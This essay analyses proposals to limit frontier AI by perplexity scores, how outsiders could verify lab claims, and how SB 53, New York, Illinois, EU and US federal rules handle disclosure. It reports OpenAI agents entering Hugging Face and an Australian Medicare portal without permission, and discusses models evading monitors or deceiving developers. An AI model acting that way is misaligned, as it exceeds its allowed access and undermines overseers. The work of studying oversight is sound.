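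Ivanov dealt with contamination differently, using only text that appeared after his models' training data ended. An independent tester could do the same for frontier models. For each round, the tester would collect new text, ask every developer to run its base model on it, and publish the text afterwards. The tester would need the probabilities each base model gave to the text, but not the model's weights or design. That is far less access than METR's staff have at Anthropic. Ordinary customers usually can't run the test because companies sell access to the finished model but not the base model.

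A limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat, because a company near the limit would want its model to score worse on the test. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. A tester could defeat this by mixing 1% of a simpler model's predictions into the model's own, which removes the infinity and adds at most about 0.01 to the log-perplexity elsewhere. It might be harder to notice that a company had submitted an older version of its model, so the tester would also have to confirm which model it was testing.

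### Whether the score tracks dangerous abilities

A model with a better perplexity score isn't necessarily right more often. Suppose models A and B each predict two tokens. Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and in the second case gives a wrong token 0.6. Model B gives both correct tokens 0.55. Model A has the better score because its perplexity is lower, at 1.67 to model B's 1.82, but its best guess is right only once, while B's is right both times. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers for the general point that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

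Perplexity also leaves out whatever a company does after pretraining, which is a bigger problem for a limit. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this among the metric's weaknesses, since reasoning in a chain of thought makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4, but their base models scored about the same. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over the next two years, including its first reasoning models.

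Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

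If this holds for closed frontier models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to work the limit still allowed, and Ivanov warns that his trend might not hold if they did. Still, halving the speed would give the people who build monitors, vaccines and software patches about twice as long to prepare for each new level of ability.

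Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that no one had predicted where they would fall on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't obvious beforehand, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. This uncertainty makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary, but it is also the best reason to have a general limit, because a test for a specific danger only works if somebody has thought of that danger.

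A general limit can't replace those tests either. OpenAI's score on its own code is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a company could train a model on much more biology without changing that score.

The scale also has an unknown floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the log-perplexity can't reach zero, and Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger jumps in ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the unpredictable part of OpenAI's test is 0.60. An improvement from 0.91 to 0.83 then removes about a quarter of the avoidable error, while an equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of it. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

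### The proposed limits

Pachocki's limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements," and developers would commit not to cross the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he gives the example of a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. He expects today's auditing methods to get worse as models become more aware of when they are being tested. AI will probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts it will help fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

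Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but that this range isn't the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt. He didn't propose a number for that ceiling.

In OpenAI's post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and propose two principles. The first is to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the requirement for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

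Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The lack of a number for the limit matters because only OpenAI and Microsoft have published scores. A limit close to OpenAI's best score might mainly stop OpenAI while others caught up, or mainly stop a rival that is already ahead. Outsiders can't tell which, so they don't know how much OpenAI is offering to give up.

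The lack of a checker is probably a more serious gap than the missing number, because companies could negotiate a number but couldn't rely on it if each did its own measuring. The post acknowledges that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment," which makes it more important to know who will do the judging. As for penalties, Altman has linked the idea to the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but the accord isn't legally enforceable.

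Despite these gaps, perplexity has advantages over the obvious alternatives. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thought it a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because researchers are also learning to use each chip more efficiently. If that efficiency doubled every year, a company could stay within a fixed limit on computing power and still do effectively four times as much training after two years. A limit on perplexity would cover improvements in pretraining wherever they came from.

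Developers can also see the loss throughout a training run and often predict its final value. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could therefore use a forecast to plan its training, and an auditor could ask for the forecast before the run started. Most tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model has been trained.

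Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for this purpose and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft's promise to keep reporting its progress does not commit it to stopping at any particular score.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's proofs

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores or explain why it considers them a poor measure. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains them, though he says he has no private information. Anthropic may have a legal reason to stay silent. It recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz writes that it is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which publishing new figures could be risky. In its share prospectus, Anthropic says that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release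 timelines."

In September, Anthropic had published the R&D Automation Index, which reported that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. The index measures how much of the research AI leads. Perplexity doesn't measure this, because a base model can improve quickly whether people or AI had the ideas. Pachocki considers it an advantage that perplexity works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process." But a regulator worried about secret, automated research also needs to know the degree of automation. If the index rose while perplexity hardly changed, AI might be doing a lot of routine work, whereas rapid progress on both would be more alarming.

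Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 26% from public information. An outsider would need records of the work, the rules for deciding that Claude led it, and the weight given to each task. If Claude leads 20 small tasks and people lead one project that takes as long as all 20 together, Claude's share is about 95% when every task counts equally but only 50% when tasks are weighted by time.

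Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might give Claude too much credit. The February figure of under 1% is slight evidence against this, because a model that wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led would have produced a figure of about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. This evidence applies to the August figure only if the rater and the rules were the same in both months. It may also have been harder to tell who was leading in August, when people and Claude were presumably sharing more of the work. METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle much of this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves and publishing how often they agreed with the model.

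OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are easier to check. Many of the 722 come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anyone can run that check without trusting OpenAI or its model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would also pass the check. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those results by hand.

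A correct proof doesn't show how a model arrived at it. A model that solved 722 of 1,000 problems would be far more reliable than one that solved 722 of 100,000. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to learn how many problems the model attempted, how much computing power it used, and how much help it got from people.

The manuscripts show a minimum level of ability for the unreleased model, which is useful to a government even without a record of its failures. If the proofs are correct, they also give some support to Pachocki's claim that his models suddenly became good at mathematics, though they can't show that lower perplexity was the cause. But mathematics suits this kind of evidence unusually well, because a proof is easy to check and rarely dangerous to publish. OpenAI couldn't responsibly release 722 working cyberattacks to show how well a model can hack. For dangerous abilities, outsiders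 will usually have to rely on scores they can't check or on evaluators with private access.

### Whether shared scores slow a race

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They say that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost" to the company. With a shared measure, a company could promise to stay within a limit as long as its rivals did, and would know when they had exceeded it.

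Such a promise depends on how quickly a company would discover that a rival had broken it. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month while both stay within a limit, and 1 a month once both exceed it. A company that secretly exceeds it alone gains 4 a month, until its rival finds out after *d* months and does the same. Each company values a gain next month at a fraction *δ* of the same gain now. Staying within the limit is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and cheating is worth (4 − 3*δ*^*d*)/(1 − *δ*), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

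*δ*^*d* ≥ 1/3.

With *δ* = 0.9, a company has no reason to cheat if its rival would find out within ten months. With *δ* = 0.7, the rival would have to find out within three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why frequent, verified scores would help, especially when companies are impatient. The calculation holds only if a company can still respond after it discovers the cheating. If a company could gain a decisive lead by exceeding the limit for a few months, someone would have to check before the training run.

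However, published scores let companies see how close their rivals are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, knowing this can lead them to cut corners on safety. OpenAI has taken this risk before getting most of the benefit, because companies can already compare their positions but haven't agreed on a limit. Microsoft now knows that its base model is roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's and behind OpenAI's best. Every competitor can also see from the curve that pretraining began to produce gains again with GPT-5.3, so a company that had lost interest in better base models might invest in them again.

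It's too early to tell which effect will be stronger. Microsoft replied within about a day, giving a score and speaking warmly about coordinating the pace of development. If another laboratory replied by speeding up its next training run, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

Publishing scores for released models is probably low-risk, because rivals can already test the products and have a fair idea of where they stand. They would learn more from scores for unreleased models. Companies could therefore publish only the scores for released models and give the others to a verifier, who would announce only whether each company was within the agreed limit. Rivals would then know that everyone was keeping to the agreement, but not how close any company was to the limit. The public would get less warning of what was coming than it got from OpenAI's graph, so the verifier would also need permission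 to warn people if an unreleased model turned out to be dangerous.

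## Laws that require, protect or limit publication

OpenAI published its perplexity scores by choice, but the European Union and three American states now require developers to publish some information. Their laws cover facts about risk and do not require developers to publish their research. Many of the more revealing facts go to a government office that keeps them confidential.

Larkspur is an invented company, used here to show how these laws differ. It is based in San Francisco and has revenue of $2 billion a year. It trained a model called L4 with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, and will soon sell access to it in the United States and Europe. Larkspur also has a stronger model that only its own researchers use, a new method used to train both models, and studies in which L4 did worse than a competitor's model.

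### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Larkspur is a large developer, so it has to publish two documents.

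- A safety framework explains how Larkspur decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it uses outside testers. It also has to cover the risks of models that Larkspur uses only internally. If Larkspur materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- A transparency report comes out no later than L4 does. It gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and summarises Larkspur's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

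A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. Larkspur therefore does not have to disclose whether L4 gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants.

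SB 53's timing rule would have settled most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim that a public preview is an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend while advertising the model as better than competitors' models. If the law had been in force and Gemini was above the threshold, Google would probably have needed to publish a report on the preview's first day instead of three weeks later.

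But the report might not contain much. SB 53 requires "summaries" but sets no minimum length or detail, so one sentence about each danger might be enough. Larkspur can also redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. Larkspur first decides what is necessary, and the law gives no agency an express right to inspect the original, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

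Larkspur can keep most of its unfavourable studies private. The report has to cover assessments that the company carried out under its own framework, and a comparison of L4's mathematics scores with a competitor's isn't one. Suppose one study found that L4 was more likely than the competitor's model to help with a biological weapon. Larkspur might still be able to leave the study out of the report if it ran it outside the framework, but SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company couldn't then advertise L4 as the safest model in biology. This is a useful limit on selective publication, but it only works if someone finds out about the study.

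The training method never has to leave the building. No part of SB 53 asks how a developer made its model more capable.

#### Promises a company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise to test for some danger becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.05% of Larkspur's yearly revenue, and the bad publicity would probably cost the company more.

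Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can easily break the promise "We will test every model for hacking ability every two weeks", but it is almost impossible to break "we will test models at appropriate intervals". If Larkspur replaces the first promise with the second, it has to publish and justify the change, so outsiders can see the promise weaken, though they can't see any promises that the company's lawyers removed from the first draft.

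Most of these requirements don't apply to small developers. A laboratory with little revenue doesn't count as large, however much it has raised from investors, so it doesn't need a framework. If it never lets anyone use its model, it doesn't need a transparency report either. Safe Superintelligence may be in this position. It would still have to report critical safety incidents if it trained a model above the threshold, but the section on civil penalties refers only to large developers.

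#### What only the state sees

SB 53 requires developers to report two kinds of information to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. A large developer must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Any frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

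Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so Larkspur's stronger model is partly visible to the state but almost invisible to everyone else. Charnock and colleagues also wanted developers to publish summaries about such models, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. Anonymity may be difficult to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If only one incident occurs in a year, readers will guess which company was involved unless the office leaves out nearly all the useful detail.

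SB 53's definition of an incident has turned out to be too narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

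In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation. The recommendations include ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Lawmakers would still have to turn them into a bill.

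SB 53 also protects some employees who might tell the state what a company has left out. Larkspur can't use a contract, even one that bans all criticism of the company for life, to stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It can't retaliate against an employee who makes such a report, either. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so it wouldn't have helped the scientists who told the Financial Times about DeepMind's blocked papers.

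### New York and Illinois

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. The text of the law has already influenced other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York and Illinois as using the same core template, so Larkspur could publish nearly the same framework and transparency report in all three states.

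New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also defines large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power.

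The remaining differences from California are small but mostly favour overseers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail," words that SB 53 lacks. Larkspur would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. It would also need the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

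New York can add to these duties without passing another law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, including after an incident. One good use of this power would be to require developers to publish an account of each serious incident once they have fixed the weakness that caused it. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so such a rule might be the only way the public would routinely learn about these incidents.

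The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so their researchers don't have to write a corporate safety framework before publishing an experiment. The exemption makes little difference for now, because hardly any academic project reaches the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Developers have to register with the state from January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028.

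Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit of Larkspur would go as follows.

1. Larkspur chooses and pays an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of Larkspur's published documents. Larkspur may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
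3. The auditor writes a report on whether Larkspur substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, how it deviated from them, and how good its internal controls are.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkspur publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

The audit partly solves the problem of redactions, since someone outside the company reads the redacted passages. State officials still may not see them. Larkspur sends the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, the act again allows redactions. An auditor paid by Larkspur could therefore know more about the company than the officials who regulate it.

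The audit is also narrower than most readers will want, because it checks only whether Larkspur did what the law and its own framework required. If the framework were weak, an auditor could still truthfully certify that Larkspur had followed it, but it would then be misleading to say that L4 had "passed an independent safety audit".

California has since passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. These standards might help with a problem that Illinois leaves open, which is that an auditor who wants Larkspur's business again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

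### What Brussels sees and what the public sees

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European market, so being based in San Francisco does not exempt Larkspur. The duties for new models began in August 2025. The act lets the European Commission fine these developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkspur could be fined up to $60 million.

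Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act require a model's developer to give different information to different groups. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model. Companies that build products on the model get documentation of its abilities and limitations. The Commission's AI Office can ask for technical documentation that includes the model's design, its number of parameters, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices.

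Larkspur would therefore have to explain its training method to the AI Office if asked, though officials must keep trade secrets confidential. No American state can require this under the laws described above. The AI Office would probably not need the information often, but if researchers discovered that a training method taught models to hide their mistakes, the office could find out which companies used it without waiting for them to publish.

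The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk," which it presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training L4 took 30 times as many. Larkspur must notify the Commission, test L4, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission publishes a list of these models, so the public at least learns that L4 is one of them.

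Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

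This phrase gives companies a lot of discretion. Larkspur could argue that publishing a summary isn't necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. The better reading is that publication is useful for assessing almost any serious risk, because outside scientists often notice weaknesses that a regulator misses. Europe's arrangement is stronger than California's if the AI Office is competent and well staffed. If it isn't, Europe's is weaker, because outsiders have less material they could use to discover that.

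The table compares California's SB 53 with the European rules, assuming that Larkspur has signed the Code.

| Information about Larkspur | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | AI Office sees all of it; public summary if necessary |
| L4's risk assessments | Public summary | AI Office gets a detailed report; public summary if necessary |
| L4's training content | No duty | Public summary |
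| L4's training method | No duty | AI Office, on request |
| Risks of the internal model | Confidential summary to the state | Possibly nothing |
| Studies in which a competitor did better | No duty, unless part of a risk assessment | No duty to publish |

(A separate California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to publish some information about their training data.)

Larkspur's public disclosures can inform oversight in more than one jurisdiction, since anyone in Brussels can read the report it must publish for California. But the AI Office keeps confidential what it learns about L4's training method, and a Californian official who wanted the same facts would have no obvious way to get them.

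### How far research and open models are exempt

The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before the model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A university group can therefore train a model, experiment on it and publish the results without writing documentation for the Commission. Larkspur sells L4, so it can't claim the scientific exclusion for that model, even though its scientists also study it.

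These exclusions protect research whether or not anyone publishes it. Larkspur's internal model might count as research until it goes on the market, and the company might keep it at that stage for years. An explanatory passage in the act adds that a company doesn't place its own model on the market if it uses the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Larkspur could tell the AI Office that its best model only does research, but the AI Office could respond that the research produces L4, which is a product. It isn't clear who would win. European law therefore only partly addresses Stix and colleagues' worry about secret, automated research, even though the AI Office has broader powers than any American state.

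Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation for the AI Office or the documentation for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The reasoning is that people can learn much of the same information by examining the model.

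This exemption stops in three places.

- An open-source developer still has to publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Weights don't reveal either of these.
- A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, however open it is. If Larkspur released L4's weights, it would have the same duties as before.
- The licence has to be really free. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't accept licences that restrict a model to research, for example, or charge for its use.

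The second limit depends on a threshold that a very influential model can miss. DeepSeek reported that V3-Base, the model underneath R1, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training DeepSeek's V3-Base took a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that turned V3-Base into R1 took little computation by comparison. A company releasing a model like R1 in Europe today would therefore probably qualify for the open-source exemption, although R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and spread to millions of computers that nobody can monitor. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its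 abilities or number of users, but it would have to notice the model first. SB 53 gives California no such power. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and R1 is a good reason to update it.

### How publication avoids export controls

The rules so far either require publication or don't interfere with it. American export rules can still affect publication, because they can restrict what a company shares privately while letting it publish the same material.

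The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information to certain countries. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export too. But the rules don't cover information that has been "published," meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a public website.

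US export controls also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. This exclusion goes back to a 1985 directive by President Reagan, which aimed to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Universities rely on it heavily, because without it a professor might need a licence to discuss an unfinished paper with a foreign student.

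Suppose the government put Larkspur's training method on the control list. Larkspur would need a licence to email a description to a partner in a restricted country, but it could put the same description on its website, where the partner and everyone else in that country could read it. (Few AI training methods are on the list at the moment, so this matters mainly if the controls expand.)

The exclusion has some justification. A government can't usefully control information that is already public, and a rule against publishing science would raise serious constitutional objections in the United States. Sharing research secretly with one foreign company may also be worse than publishing it in some cases, because American defenders don't get the information. But when a technology helps attackers more than defenders, as Shevlane and Dafoe feared AI often would, the exclusion permits publication,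 which is the more dangerous choice.

Export controls exempt fundamental research, but a company that forbids its researchers to publish for competitive reasons is no longer doing fundamental research as the regulations define it. Export controls can therefore apply to its work, even if the same work would have been exempt at DeepMind ten years ago.

#### The rule on model weights

The US government came close to applying export controls to frontier models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on the weights of advanced AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for American companies and those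 from a group of close allies.

The control did not cover published weights. Larkspur would have needed permission to install L4 on a customer's computers in a country without an exception, but not to post L4's weights online for anyone to download. At the time, the bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, and it thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks.

The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. If another company had released an open model stronger than L4, the control on L4 would have lapsed. This makes some sense, since restricting L4 would achieve little if anyone could download a better model. But it would have let one company remove the controls on several other companies' models by publishing its own, without the government having any say.

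Few companies would probably have published valuable weights just to avoid applying for a licence, because they would have lost the income from selling access. The loophole would have mattered more for a company that already wanted to release its weights, or one that had fallen behind and had little left to sell.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule's treatment of published weights was therefore never tested in practice.

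### Three dates in the Medicare case

These laws do little good if a developer discovers a problem too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September.

As a rough estimate from the months alone, OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to discover the access, and between one and 60 more to tell the Australian government. In total, the government was unaware of it for at least nine weeks, and perhaps as long as 17.

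During that time the government couldn't check what the agent had done, close the route it had used, or decide whether to warn patients. Some evidence may not last that long, because many organisations delete routine computer records after a few weeks or months. Australia was also exposed to any other company's agent that could have used the same route. These problems would exist even if the agent had done no harm, because the government would still have to establish that months later.

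A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from the day OpenAI discovered the access, Australia would have known by 3 September at the latest, and under California's 15-day deadline by 15 September. But both deadlines begin when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so neither would have shortened the wait from June to August. Institutional oversight can require a company to report what it knows, but OpenAI would have known sooner only with better technical oversight of its agents.

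The American deadlines probably wouldn't have applied anyway. Access to a portal isn't a critical safety incident under either law unless it contributed to a disaster, caused death or injury through a loss of control, or involved the kind of deception the laws describe. Even a reportable incident would have gone to a state office in Sacramento or New York. SB 53 lets California share reports with its legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office can share them with "other governmental entities," which might include Australia.

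The obvious fix is to add a duty to notify the victim. A developer that discovers its agent has entered someone else's system without permission should tell both the owner and the regulator within a few days, whatever the damage. The public account can wait until the owner has fixed the weakness. This would be less work for companies than it sounds, because a notice needs only the time, the system and what the developer knows so far. It also avoids the usual objection to publication, since the notice goes to the people whose system has the weakness.

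### The federal government's voluntary approach

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. Congress was considering one in October 2026, the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management and third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal act could leave the public with less information than it has now.

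In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. There are good reasons to classify a test of whether a model can attack a power grid, but less apparent reason to keep the system's rules secret. In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the rules. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Without the rules, the public can't tell how rigorously a model that went through the process was tested.

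On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, which the accord calls layers of controls and audits.

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensures that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
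2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four requires a company to publish anything. The accord refers to developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public," but the auditor's report goes to the board. If Larkspur signed, and its auditor found that the monitors missed half of all planted violations, Larkspur would have to fix the problem but would not have to tell anyone outside the company about it. Illinois, by contrast, will require Larkspur to publish at least a redacted audit.

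Outsiders would have trouble comparing the audits even if companies released them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. Shared standards could eventually help, as might the standards body that Hassabis proposed, but the companies would be writing the standards for their own audits. The meetings could also get them into legal trouble. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Publishing the standards and minutes would be a simple way to show that competitors were discussing safety and not prices.

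*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as "morally binding." According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring compare it to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. As in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody has the authority to decide whether a company has kept its commitments.

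California law may give the accord slightly more force than its drafters intended. A company that signed it doesn't have to say anything about its audits. But if the company tells the public that an independent auditor has confirmed its protection against catastrophic risks when the auditor has not, the state can seek a penalty for a misleading statement.
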